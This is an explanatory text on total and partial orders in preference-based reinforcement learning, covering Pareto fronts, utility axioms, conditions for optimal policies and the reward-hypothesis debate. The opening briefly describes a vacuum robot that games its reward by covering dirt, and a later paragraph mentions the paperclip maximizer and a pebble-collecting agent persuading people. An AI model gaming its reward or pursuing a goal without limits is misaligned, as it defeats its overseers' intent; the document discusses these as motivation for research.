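# Total and partial orders in preference learning, and when a Pareto front replaces a single optimal policy

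## Trajectories, preference relations and what "optimal" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. In its standard form, a designer writes a reward function, which gives the agent a number after each action, and the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the largest total. Such a function is hard to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns reward once all the dirt is gone but detects dirt only through a camera, so it may simply cover the dirt up.

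In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent is not given a reward function. Instead, a person compares two samples of behaviour and judges which is better, and the agent learns from many such judgements. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compares short segments of behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same structure in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for fine-tuning language models.

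The judgements concern pairs, but the agent needs a target for its behaviour as a whole. If the judgements rank every course of behaviour from worst to best, the natural target is the top of the ranking. If some pairs are unranked, there may be no top. Researchers who accept such pairs usually aim for the Pareto front instead, which is the set of all options that no other option beats. The choice between the two targets depends on a few definitions from order theory, and some of the best-known statements about it are slightly wrong.

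### A decision process without rewards

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process without rewards, so nothing in it makes one outcome better than another. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) defines it by five parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a number of steps H (the horizon), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the probability of each starting state. For a delivery robot, a state might record its position and what is in front of it, and an action might be "turn left" or "slow down".

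A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to step H. A policy is a rule for how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. Once the environment is fixed, the policy determines how likely each trajectory is. For a policy π that looks only at the current state, the probability of a trajectory is the product

μ(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

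where μ is the starting distribution and p is the rule for the next state. Drago and colleagues also allow policies that depend on everything that has happened so far, and the product then has the same form with a longer memory.

With S states and A actions, there are at most (S × A)^H trajectories of length H, but there are infinitely many policies because a policy can give an action any probability between 0 and 1.

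The vocabulary also applies outside robotics. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, use it to describe a conversation with a language model. The user's messages are the agent's observations, the model's replies are its actions, and the whole exchange is a trajectory.

We now add preferences between trajectories to this process. A pairwise preference is a judgement about two trajectories, for instance that this delivery went better than that one. Wirth and colleagues assume that the expert's answers are partly random, since experts make mistakes, and that the agent sees only a sample of those answers. Both are problems of learning, but the question of what counts as optimal comes first, because even an agent that knew every judgement perfectly would face it.

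### Four relations from one

The relation A ≽ B, meaning "A is at least as good as B", is enough to describe every way two trajectories can compare. In their preliminary survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) obtain four cases by checking the relation in both directions.

| A ≽ B? | B ≽ A? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | A is better than B |
| no | yes | A is worse than B |
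| yes | yes | A and B are indifferent |
| no | no | A and B are incomparable |

The incomparability in the last row is a possible result of an evaluation, not a gap in the data. As the economist Amartya Sen points out (Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*), when two options are unranked, "A is at least as good as B" is false and so is the reverse, so both comparisons have definite answers. An expert may also fail to answer because the question was unclear or the information poor, and the two cases can look the same in a dataset.

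Indifference and incomparability are also easy to confuse, and the field's literature has done so. In the list of notation in their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues call two choices indifferent when neither is strictly preferred, which fits both the third and fourth rows. This definition works when every pair is comparable, but anyone who wants to allow incomparable pairs has to start from "at least as good as", as the 2013 survey does. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) include the distinction in the feedback by having an expert give each pair of trajectories one of four labels, one for each row.

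To count as a ranking, the relation must be reflexive (every trajectory is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C). In preference learning, such a relation is commonly called a partial order, and ties are possible. Mathematicians call it a "preorder" and reserve "order" for the case in which no two distinct items tie. If at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A also holds for every pair, the relation is complete and the ranking is a total order.

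Complete preferences form a total order only if they are also transitive. This condition also applies to the claim by Wirth and colleagues that strict preferences, where exactly one trajectory of each pair is better, imply a total order. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has ranked every pair but has no overall ranking of the three and no best trajectory.

### A delivery robot with two scores

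Suppose a delivery robot can complete its round in four ways, and its overseer values speed and care. Each trajectory has a score on both, and higher is better.

| Trajectory | Speed | Care | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | none |
| Careful | 0 | 10 | none |
| Middling | 4 | 4 | none |
| Poor | 3 | 3 | Middling |

The pair of scores is a vector utility. One trajectory is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on both objectives. It Pareto-dominates the other if it also scores higher on at least one. Conflicts between objectives are the standard motivation for vector utilities. Drago and colleagues (2026), for example, use speed versus safety in autonomous driving.

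The four trajectories form six pairs, and dominance ranks only one of them, placing Middling above Poor. It does not rank Fast against Careful. Nor does it rank Fast against Poor, because Poor scores 3 on care and Fast scores 0. An overseer might well value ten points of speed more than three of care, but that judgement requires a rate of exchange between the two, which dominance does not use.

Fast, Careful and Middling are therefore non-dominated, and they form the Pareto front of this set of trajectories. Whether a trajectory is on the front depends on which others are in the set. Without Middling, Poor would be on the front too, since neither Fast nor Careful dominates it.

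The example also shows how incomparability differs from a tie, since a small improvement to one option breaks a tie but may leave two incomparable options incomparable. If Fast and Careful were tied, improving Fast slightly, to (11, 0), would make it better than Careful, because by transitivity anything better than one of two tied options is better than the other. But (11, 0) and (0, 10) are still incomparable.

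### Does a total order give a single optimum?

Wirth and Fürnkranz write, "Total orders guarantee a single optimal solution." They add that if some pairs are incomparable, the preferences form a partial order, which has no unique highest rank, so one can determine only a set of non-dominated solutions, the Pareto front. In the 2026 paper, Drago and colleagues list the total order over trajectories and the existence of a single optimal behaviour among the things lost in moving from one utility number to several.

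This works as an informal summary, but it needs corrections before it holds as a theorem. The corrections matter because the arguments for and against a single optimum depend on the claim.

A total order can have several best options. If the robot may pass a lamp post on the left or on the right and the overseer does not mind which, both trajectories may be at the top. The overseer is indifferent between any two best options, because each is at least as good as every other option. All the best options therefore share one rank, and the robot can pick one at random without doing worse by the overseer's preferences.

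There may also be no best option, even when every pair of options is ranked. If the robot could drive at any speed below some limit but not at the limit itself, and faster were always better, then for every speed there would be a better one. This cannot happen with finitely many trajectories, as in the process described above. But there are infinitely many policies, so the existence of a best one has to be proved.

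A more serious gap lies between ranking trajectories and ranking policies. The agent chooses a policy, which in an uncertain world amounts to a lottery over trajectories. Suppose an overseer, unlike the one above, ranks Fast over Middling and Middling over Poor. One policy always produces Middling, while another produces Fast half the time and Poor the other half. The overseer's ranking is a total order on the three trajectories, but it does not determine which policy is better. Wirth and Fürnkranz call the step from preferences over trajectories to preferences over policies the key one. It is trivial only when policies and environment are deterministic, so that each policy yields one trajectory from a given start. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that even a total order on the lotteries does not suffice without a further condition.

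The other half of the claim is too strong, because a partial order with incomparable pairs may still have a single best option. If the robot had a fifth trajectory, Ideal, with scores (10, 10), Fast and Careful would remain incomparable, but Ideal would dominate all four other trajectories and be the only one on the front. Incomparable pairs leave several candidates to choose from only if no other option dominates either member of the pair.

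### Maximum and maximal

Order theory distinguishes two meanings of "best". A maximum is at least as good as every option, while a maximal option is one that no option beats. Sen calls a maximum "optimal" and complains that writers on reasoned choice often overlook the difference. In his smallest example, neither of two options is better than the other and they are not equally good, so both are maximal and neither is optimal.

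Every maximum is maximal, since nothing can be better than an option that is at least as good as everything. The converse holds when the ranking is complete. If x is maximal, then no other option y is better than x. Because the ranking is complete, either x is better than y or the two tie, so x is at least as good as y. This is true for every y, so x is a maximum. Without completeness the proof fails, because "y is not better than x" no longer implies "x is at least as good as y".

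A finite, non-empty partial order always has at least one maximal option, meaning one that no other option beats. We can find one by starting at any option and repeatedly moving to a better one until none exists. The search can't return to an earlier option, because by transitivity that option would then be better than itself. Since there are finitely many options, the search must eventually stop at a maximal one. Starting from Poor, it moves to Middling and stops there, while starting from Fast, it stops immediately.

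The climb also shows that every option that is not maximal lies below one that is, so a chooser who looks only at the maximal options never misses an improvement. It follows that a finite partial order has a maximum if and only if all its maximal options are indifferent to one another. If they are, each of them is at least as good as every option. If two of them are incomparable, there is no maximum, because a maximum would have to be at least as good as both and strictly better than at least one, which would then not be maximal. The robot is in this second situation, with three maximal trajectories and no maximum.

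An infinite set may also have an empty Pareto front. For example, if the robot can always drive slightly faster, no speed is maximal.

In standard reinforcement learning, an optimal policy is a maximum, meaning its expected reward is at least as high as that of any other policy. "Pareto-optimal", as Drago and colleagues' 2025 paper and the multi-objective literature generally use it, is a much weaker guarantee. It means that the policy is a maximal element of the dominance ranking, so no other policy dominates it, but it need not be at least as good as every other policy.

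### What a plain sum adds

The quickest way to get a maximum for the robot is to add the two scores. Fast and Careful then have 10 each, Middling has 8 and Poor has 6. Any assignment of one number to each trajectory gives a total order, because any two numbers are comparable. Conversely, one can represent any total order on finitely many trajectories by numbering the ranks from the bottom. A scalar utility therefore excludes incomparability before anyone has looked at a single judgement.

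A trajectory that dominates another must also have the higher total, so ranking by the sum keeps Middling above Poor. The sum therefore completes the partial order by keeping its one strict ranking and adding rankings for the five open pairs. Fast and Careful tie, and both rank above Middling and Poor. Middling was on the Pareto front but is no longer optimal. An overseer whose preferences followed the sum would consider Fast and Careful equally good, and one extra point of speed would make Fast the single best trajectory.

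The five new rankings come from the scales used for speed and care. Suppose an engineer records care in units half the size, so that every care score doubles. Careful becomes (0, 20), Middling (4, 8) and Poor (3, 6), while Fast stays at (10, 0). Middling still dominates Poor, and no other option dominates another. The sums are now 20 for Careful, 12 for Middling, 10 for Fast and 9 for Poor. The change of units has moved Fast from joint first to third, behind Middling. If the original units already express how much speed the overseer would trade for care, then the original sum is right and the second is a mistake. The partial order alone cannot show whether the original units express that trade-off.

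The literature is divided on what an agent should aim for in such a case. One position is that the ranking of behaviour should be complete, or that training may safely treat it as complete, and that the agent should learn a single optimal policy. Opponents hold that some pairs of behaviours really are incomparable and that the agent should aim for the whole set of non-dominated policies, the Pareto front. An intermediate position is to treat the front as a list of candidates from which a person or a rule later chooses the one policy the agent runs.

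## The case for a total order and a single optimum

Supporters of a total order start from the fact that an agent has to act. A delivery robot at a junction can take the fast corridor or the quiet one, and even standing still produces a trajectory. Its program will pick between Fast and Careful whether or not the overseer ever ranked them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, treat the ability to compare outcomes as a prerequisite for making any decision.

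If the robot reliably takes Fast when both corridors are open, an observer can record the ranking "Fast over Careful". Economists call a ranking inferred from choices a revealed preference. On this view, if a designer leaves a pair unranked, the agent still ends up with a ranking, but it comes from an unexamined accident of the code, such as which option is first in a list. The designer would do better to choose the ranking openly and give it to the agent.

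A total order also makes an optimal policy easier to compute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) recalls that, with a reward for each step, every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and that dynamic programming finds it. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step. For each state, it records the best total the agent can still earn, then uses those records to compute the ones a step earlier. It can discard every worse continuation because a single number ranks them. If two continuations were incomparable, it would have to keep both, and the number of continuations to keep could grow with every step back.

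The argument from action does not establish a total order. To act, an agent needs only a maximal option, meaning one that no other option beats, and a finite set always has one. If a robot picks Fast from Fast, Middling and Careful, its choice does not show how Middling compares with Careful. Nor does it show that Fast is at least as good as Careful, since the robot could have tossed a coin among the maximal options. Supporters of a total order therefore also need to argue that the agent should choose by a ranking that someone can state and check.

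### Ranking trajectories is not enough

Suppose the designer accepts that claim, and the overseer ranks Fast over Middling and Middling over Careful. As in the earlier example with Fast, Middling and Poor, the ranking doesn't determine whether a sure Middling is better than a coin flip between Fast and Careful. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh attribute this to missing information about how much better one outcome is than the next.

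If Fast is worth 1 and Careful is worth 0, any value between them for Middling respects the order. A coin flip between Fast and Careful is worth their average, 0.5. The robot should therefore choose Middling if it is worth 0.7 and the coin flip if Middling is worth 0.3. Two overseers can rank every trajectory the same way and still want the robot to make different choices.

The preferences must therefore cover lotteries over trajectories, which makes completeness a much stronger assumption. Three trajectories form only three pairs, but one can build infinitely many lotteries from them, and completeness applies to every pair of lotteries.

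### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when one number per outcome captures a person's preferences over lotteries. In their theorem, pL + (1−p)N is the lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise, and L ~ M means that the person is indifferent between L and M. The theorem has four axioms, which apply to all lotteries L, M and N.

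| Axiom | Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L | a pair with no ranking |
| Transitivity | if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for p above 0 and below 1 | a shared possibility that changes the ranking |
| Continuity | if L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1−p)N ~ M for some p | an outcome so bad that no chance of it is acceptable |

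A preference relation satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high:

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x)

Here L(x) is the probability of outcome x under L, and each sum runs over all outcomes. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

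The proof gives a procedure for assigning utilities in the robot example. We set u(Fast) = 1 and u(Careful) = 0, then ask the overseer what probability of getting Fast, with Careful otherwise, would be exactly as good as getting Middling for certain. If the answer is 0.7, then u(Middling) = 0.7. The utility of any lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and independence ensures that ranking lotteries by this average matches the overseer's preferences.

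Completeness allows the procedure to reach a single number. Suppose the overseer prefers the gamble when the chance of Fast is above 0.8, prefers Middling when it is below 0.3, and has no ranking in between. Then there is no break-even point. Every value for Middling from 0.3 to 0.8 fits the overseer's judgements, and the overseer has no ranking between Middling and the coin flip. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that completeness permits indifference between an apple and a banana, but not the absence of any preference.

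Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the independence axiom by imagining a coin that has been tossed but not yet uncovered. If it landed heads, you get N whatever you choose, and if it landed tails, you get your choice of L or M. Your choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so you should choose as you would between L and M alone. For completeness, they offer only the remark that deciding requires comparing. The best-known defence of completeness is the money-pump argument, according to which an agent with incomplete preferences can trade itself into a loss.

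Some ordinary goals violate independence even though they rank every lottery. Bowling and colleagues show this for constrained problems, in which an agent maximizes one quantity subject to a limit on another. Suppose the delivery robot's overseer wants the highest expected speed among policies with an expected care score of at least 4. Middling, which scores 4 on both speed and care, then beats Fast, which scores 0 on care. If each is mixed with an equal chance of Careful, the Middling mixture has expected scores of 2 for speed and 7 for care, while the Fast mixture has 5 for both. Both mixtures meet the limit and the Fast mixture is quicker, so the preference reverses, which no utility function on trajectories can reproduce.

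### A total order without an optimal policy

Colaço Carr and colleagues asked how much of this an agent needs in order to have an optimal policy. Their framework, the Direct Preference Process, has three parts:

- an interface, which consists of a finite set of observations, a finite set of actions and a time horizon;
- an environment, which gives the probability of each next observation, given everything that has happened so far and the latest action;
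- a preference relation over lotteries on trajectories.

Optimality is defined here without a reward function. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, continuing with it gives a lottery at least as good as continuing with any other policy. An agent with an optimal policy therefore never has a reason to switch to another policy partway through.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a total order over lotteries does not guarantee such a policy. Their counterexample is abstract, but a robot with a horn can illustrate it. The robot acts twice, each time either staying silent or sounding the horn. It sees a light before each action and once more at the end. The first light is green, and each later one is green or red with equal probability, whatever the robot does. The overseer scores a lottery by its expected number of blasts. More blasts are better if every trajectory in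 the lottery begins "green, silent, green", and fewer are better otherwise. Every lottery has a score, so the order is total.

At the start, no policy can guarantee a second green light, so fewer blasts are better for every policy, and the best policies never sound the horn. But if the robot stays silent and the light comes up green again, every trajectory still open to it begins "green, silent, green", and sounding the horn is better. A policy that is best at the start is not best at this later point, so no policy is optimal.

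Permanent silence is still the best plan as seen from the start, but the counterexample shows that no plan remains best at every later moment. With a stranger total order, there may be no best plan even at the start. For example, an overseer might prefer a higher chance of Fast to a lower one, but rank a certainty of Fast below everything else. If the robot can produce Fast with any probability, then for every policy short of certainty there is a better one.

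### The condition that restores the optimum

Both examples break a condition that Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency, which is one half of independence. If M is at least as good as L, then mixing each with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, must leave the M mixture at least as good as the L mixture. Mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie but may not reverse it. In the horn example, mixing does reverse the preference, because a blast after "green, silent, green" is good on its own but bad once there is any chance of a different beginning.

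Their main theorem is that if the preferences are total and consistent over the lotteries the environment can produce, there is a deterministic optimal policy, meaning one that never randomizes. They also prove that a policy is optimal if, no matter the history, the agent cannot get a better lottery by taking one different action and then returning to the policy.

The proof works backwards, like dynamic programming, but compares lotteries instead of numbers. At the last step, each action leads to a lottery over complete trajectories. Because the order is total and there are finitely many actions, at least one action leads to a lottery at least as good as every other, and the policy takes such an action. A policy that randomizes gets a mixture of these lotteries, and by consistency the mixture can't beat the best of them. At each earlier step, any rival policy leads to a mixture of later situations,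 and the policy built so far does at least as well in each of them. By consistency, it also does at least as well on the mixture, and the argument repeats back to the first step.

This proof uses completeness when the policy picks a best action. If two actions led to incomparable lotteries and no third action was at least as good as both, there would be no best action. The proof doesn't use continuity, and it uses only half of independence. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so incomplete preferences may still have an optimum, as they did when the robot had its Ideal trajectory.

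Real agents also have limited memory. A robot that keeps only its last few observations can't tell some histories apart, so it must act the same way after each of them. Colaço Carr and colleagues show when such a robot can still be optimal. For every group of equally long histories that look the same to it, there must be one action that is optimal after each history in the group.

### Optimal policies without a reward function

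The theorem also covers preferences that no reward function can express. In one of the paper's examples, some trajectories involve an unacceptable risk. Say that the robot might hit a pedestrian, and let q be the probability of a collision. If q is zero, the score of a lottery is its expected utility. If q is above zero, the score is β·e^q, where β is a number below the utility of every trajectory. (β also has to be negative for the example to work, a condition missing from the paper's definition.)

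With β = −1 and no risk of a collision, Fast scores its utility of 10 and Careful scores its utility of 2. If each is mixed with a 10% chance of a collision, both score −e^0.1, about −1.11. The preference for Fast becomes a tie, which violates independence but not consistency. Continuity also fails. Careful ranks between Fast and a certain collision, so continuity requires some mixture of those two to be exactly as good as Careful. But Fast scores 10 with no risk and below −1 with any risk, so no mixture scores 2.

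By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, no reward function expresses these preferences, but they are total and consistent, so an optimal policy exists. The robot follows the best policy with no risk of collision, or the least risky policy if every policy carries some risk.

Colaço Carr and colleagues give a tie-breaking rule as another example. The overseer compares two lotteries by expected speed, and by expected care only if their expected speeds are equal. This relation is total and fully satisfies independence, but it violates continuity. It also has optimal policies, but no reward function expresses it.

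These results show that a total order, with consistency, is enough for a single best rank of policies. Giving each trajectory a single number requires further assumptions. The two claims are often made together, but a supporter of total orders can accept the first without the second.

The step matters less when the reward only has to produce the right behaviour in one environment, rather than express preferences over all lotteries. In a fixed environment with finitely many trajectories, a designer could subtract a large enough penalty for each collision, and the policy with the highest expected reward would also be optimal for the unacceptable-risk preferences. The penalty has to grow as the avoidable risks get smaller, so no fixed penalty works in every environment. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if the goal is just a particular deterministic policy that depends only on the current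 state, a reward of +1 for each action that agrees with it and −1 for any other is enough.

### From one number per trajectory to one per step

Even when a utility function exists, it assigns a value to each whole trajectory, while reinforcement learning uses a reward for each transition, meaning a state, an action and the next state. By the bound in the previous section, a robot with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps may have up to 40^20 trajectories, about 10^32, each with its own utility, but it has at most 400 transitions. Learning is far easier if each transition has a fixed reward and the utility of a trajectory is the sum of its transitions' rewards.

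The four axioms don't guarantee this. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can always define a step's reward as the change in utility it brings. But that change may depend on everything that came before, so the agent might need to remember its entire past to compute it.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh found what more is needed. They first add memorylessness, the condition that the ranking of possible futures from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. The utility of a trajectory that starts with transition t and continues with τ then takes the form

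u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t)·u(τ)

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Suppose a scratch on the parcel halves the worth of all the robot does afterwards. The overseer ranks the later routes in the same order with or without the scratch, so memorylessness holds, and the multiplier for the scratching step is 0.5.

A plain sum of rewards requires m(t) = 1 for every step. To get this, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Roughly, the past must not affect the order of the possible futures or how much the differences between them count against other risks. The scratch violates additivity because an improvement after a scratch is worth half as much in a gamble as the same improvement without one.

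Bowling and colleagues reach a similar result with a single extra axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same transition t before two different histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, known in reinforcement learning as a discount. Preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and this fifth one if and only if each transition can be given a reward and a discount such that the expected discounted sum of rewards reproduces those preferences. If γ(t) is 1 for every transition, the fifth axiom is equivalent to additivity.

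Reasonable preferences can fail these conditions. For example, an overseer may want the robot to return by the same route it took out, so which way back is better depends on the way it went out. The usual fix is to include the outward route in the state. The reward then depends only on the current transition, but there are more states to learn about.

### The reward hypothesis and its critics

These theorems bear on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, a well-known conjecture that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximization of the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, observes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a preference relation over lotteries of histories, and they show that the hypothesis then holds for exactly those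 goals that satisfy all five axioms.

Abel and colleagues point out that, because of the completeness assumption, anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals in which any two options can be compared. They ask researchers to know what they are assuming when they write down a reward and to be open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't conclude that researchers should give up rewards.

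*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a bolder thesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximizing a reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that minimizes hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recall where it hid them and some social skill to protect them. The paper's main practical example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a signal of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned to play openings, tactics and endgames well, although earlier researchers had treated these as separate problems with separate objectives.

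"Reward is enough" distinguishes its thesis from the reward hypothesis. The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can represent, while the thesis concerns which abilities emerge from pursuing any one reward. AlphaZero is evidence for the thesis because it shows that maximizing one number can produce varied and skilful behaviour where nobody disputes the goal. It is not evidence that an overseer's preferences over speed and care are complete, because winning at Go involves no conflict between speed and care.

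*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defends vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and the paper answers that weighted sums can't reach every good compromise. For example, the robot's Middling trajectory scores 4 for speed and 4 for care. If speed has weight w and care has weight 1−w, Middling always gets 4, while Fast gets 10w and Careful gets 10(1−w). One of those two is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects Middling, although neither Fast nor Careful dominates it.

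This objection is sound against weighted sums, but not against scalar utility in general. An overseer who values balance could give each trajectory a single utility equal to the lower of its two scores, which is 4 for Middling and 0 for the other two. This utility is generally not a sum of step rewards over the original states, because the robot has to track both running totals, but the state can be expanded to include them.

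Vamplew and colleagues also point to lexicographic preferences, which put one objective strictly ahead of another and so can't be represented by a scalar. The tie-breaking rule of Colaço Carr and colleagues is an example. The objection holds against scalar reward but not against a total order, because the rule still ranks every pair and has an optimal policy.

Each side presents its framework as the general one. Silver and colleagues regard learning with several objectives as a special case of the reward problem. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar is just a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors also cover scalars, but methods for scalars don't cover vectors. Bowling and colleagues add that any goal that no single reward can express must violate at least one of the five axioms. This result settles the dispute only for someone who already thinks a sensible goal has to satisfy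 all five.

The remaining disagreement is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects, and suggest that it might learn to use tools, persuade people or found a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this with the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine turns all available resources into paperclips. They argue that designers will find it easier to specify several objectives, including safety, than one number that captures everything. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and a vector that omitted an important objective would have the same flaw. Their own agent also ends up running a single policy, which it chooses from policies computed for many possible trade-offs by finding the best fit to its current utility function. On this point they differ from Silver and colleagues mainly about when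 the agent should combine the objectives.

### Learning the number from comparisons

In preference learning nobody writes the utility function down. The agent has to infer it from comparisons, and people don't answer those perfectly consistently. The standard model of such answers bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

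P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

The probability that the overseer prefers one option to another depends only on the difference in their utilities. Suppose Fast has utility 2, Middling 1 and Careful 0. The overseer then prefers Fast to Middling with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%, and Middling to Careful with the same probability. The overseer prefers Fast to Careful with probability about 88%, because the difference is 2. If two options have equal utilities, the probability is 50%.

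One can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate differences in utility from choices. If the overseer picks Fast over Middling in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. The inconsistency in the overseer's answers therefore shows how large the difference is, which a ranking alone does not. It also makes the model testable. If the overseer picks Fast over Middling 73% of the time and Middling over Careful 73% of the time, the model predicts that Fast will be picked over Careful about 88% of the time. If the actual rate were only 60% in a large sample, no set of utilities would fit all three results.

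The usual method first trains a neural network to assign a reward to each step, and the utility of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The designer fits the network by maximizing the sum, over all comparisons, of the logarithm of P(preferred over rejected), which makes the overseer's actual answers as probable as possible under the formula. The agent then searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, just as it would if a designer had written the reward by hand. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* follows this pattern with short segments of behaviour.

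Suppose one of the robot's policies produces Fast 60% of the time and Careful 40% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, so it ranks above a policy that always produces Middling, which has a utility of 1. The overseer never compared these two policies, but answers about three pairs of trajectories were enough to rank every policy the robot could follow. This is the strongest practical argument for assigning each trajectory a single number.

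That ranking assumes that two utility scales agree, which can't be checked from the comparisons alone. In the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the sizes of the utilities come from choices between gambles, while in the Bradley-Terry model they come from how often a person's answers vary. A cautious overseer might give the answers above and still prefer a sure Middling to a 40% chance of Careful. Colaço Carr and colleagues object more broadly that existing guarantees in preference learning theory assume that a reward function generates the preferences, which they describe as unrealistic and hard to verify. Like any scalar utility, the fitted reward also ranks every pair, including pairs for which the overseer had no ranking.

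## The case for allowing incomparable trajectories

According to Drago and colleagues, a common workaround when an expert can't rank two trajectories is to attribute the indecision to irrationality and discard the pair. The learned utility still ranks the discarded pair. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the completeness axiom holds, which people have doubted for as long as utility theory has existed.

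Von Neumann and Morgenstern were among those who doubted the completeness axiom. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes their remark that it is "very dubious" whether treating the axiom as valid is "appropriate or even convenient". Von Neumann and Morgenstern also had the idea of replacing the single utility with several numbers, but they didn't develop it.

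Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave the first systematic theory of utility that doesn't require every pair of options to be comparable. He thought that none of the axioms describes real people accurately, but that completeness alone is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for how a rational person should choose. Some choices are so hypothetical that nobody will ever face them, and others are too complex for intuition. People may also have only rough preferences. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefer the lottery if the two chances are swapped, and be unwilling to name the odds at which the cocoa and the lottery are equally good.

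More time or thought might settle the hypothetical and complex cases. The cocoa case is harder to dismiss, because the drinker already knows how all three drinks taste.

Someone who violates transitivity by having circular preferences has made conflicting judgements, while someone who violates completeness by not ranking Fast and Careful has made no judgement between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains only the judgements a person makes. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, add that it should be possible to complete the preferences without violating any other requirement of rationality.

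We can always complete a partial order on finitely many trajectories without breaking transitivity. We list a maximal trajectory first, together with any that tie with it, then repeat with the rest. But this gives us no reason to choose one completion over another. The delivery robot's partial order, which ranks Middling above Poor and leaves every other pair unranked, has twelve completions without ties. Some put Fast at the top, some Careful and some Middling.

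### Values without a common measure

The philosophical case for incomparability starts from goods of different kinds. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. One of his examples is the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Each career is good by its own standards, and there may be no common standard for weighing success in one against success in the other.

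Raz also argues that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. For example, someone who would name a price for giving up a friend does not understand friendship. More reflection would not remove this kind of incomparability.

A delivery company can put a price on both late parcels and scratched ones, so an overseer who can't rank Fast and Careful may simply not have calculated the costs. The case for incomparability is stronger when being careful protects pedestrians, because many people would reject any fixed exchange rate between time saved and injuries.

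### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument against completeness, which Raz also uses, tests whether two options that seem unranked could be equally good. Let Fast+ be a delivery that scores 11 for speed and 0 for care, one point faster than Fast. Suppose that the overseer knows all the scores and makes three judgements:

1. Neither Fast (10, 0) nor Careful (0, 10) is better than the other.
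2. Fast+ is better than Fast.
3. Fast+ is not better than Careful.

If the overseer's ranking is complete, judgement 1 means that Fast and Careful are tied. By transitivity, any improvement on Fast then beats Careful, which contradicts judgement 3. An overseer who stands by all three judgements must therefore give up completeness or transitivity.

Judgements 1 and 3 have to come from the overseer. Taking them from Pareto dominance would be circular, because Pareto dominance never ranks a gain in speed against a loss of care. Some overseers will reject these judgements. For example, an overseer who values a point of speed and a point of care equally will say that Fast+ beats Careful by 11 to 10.

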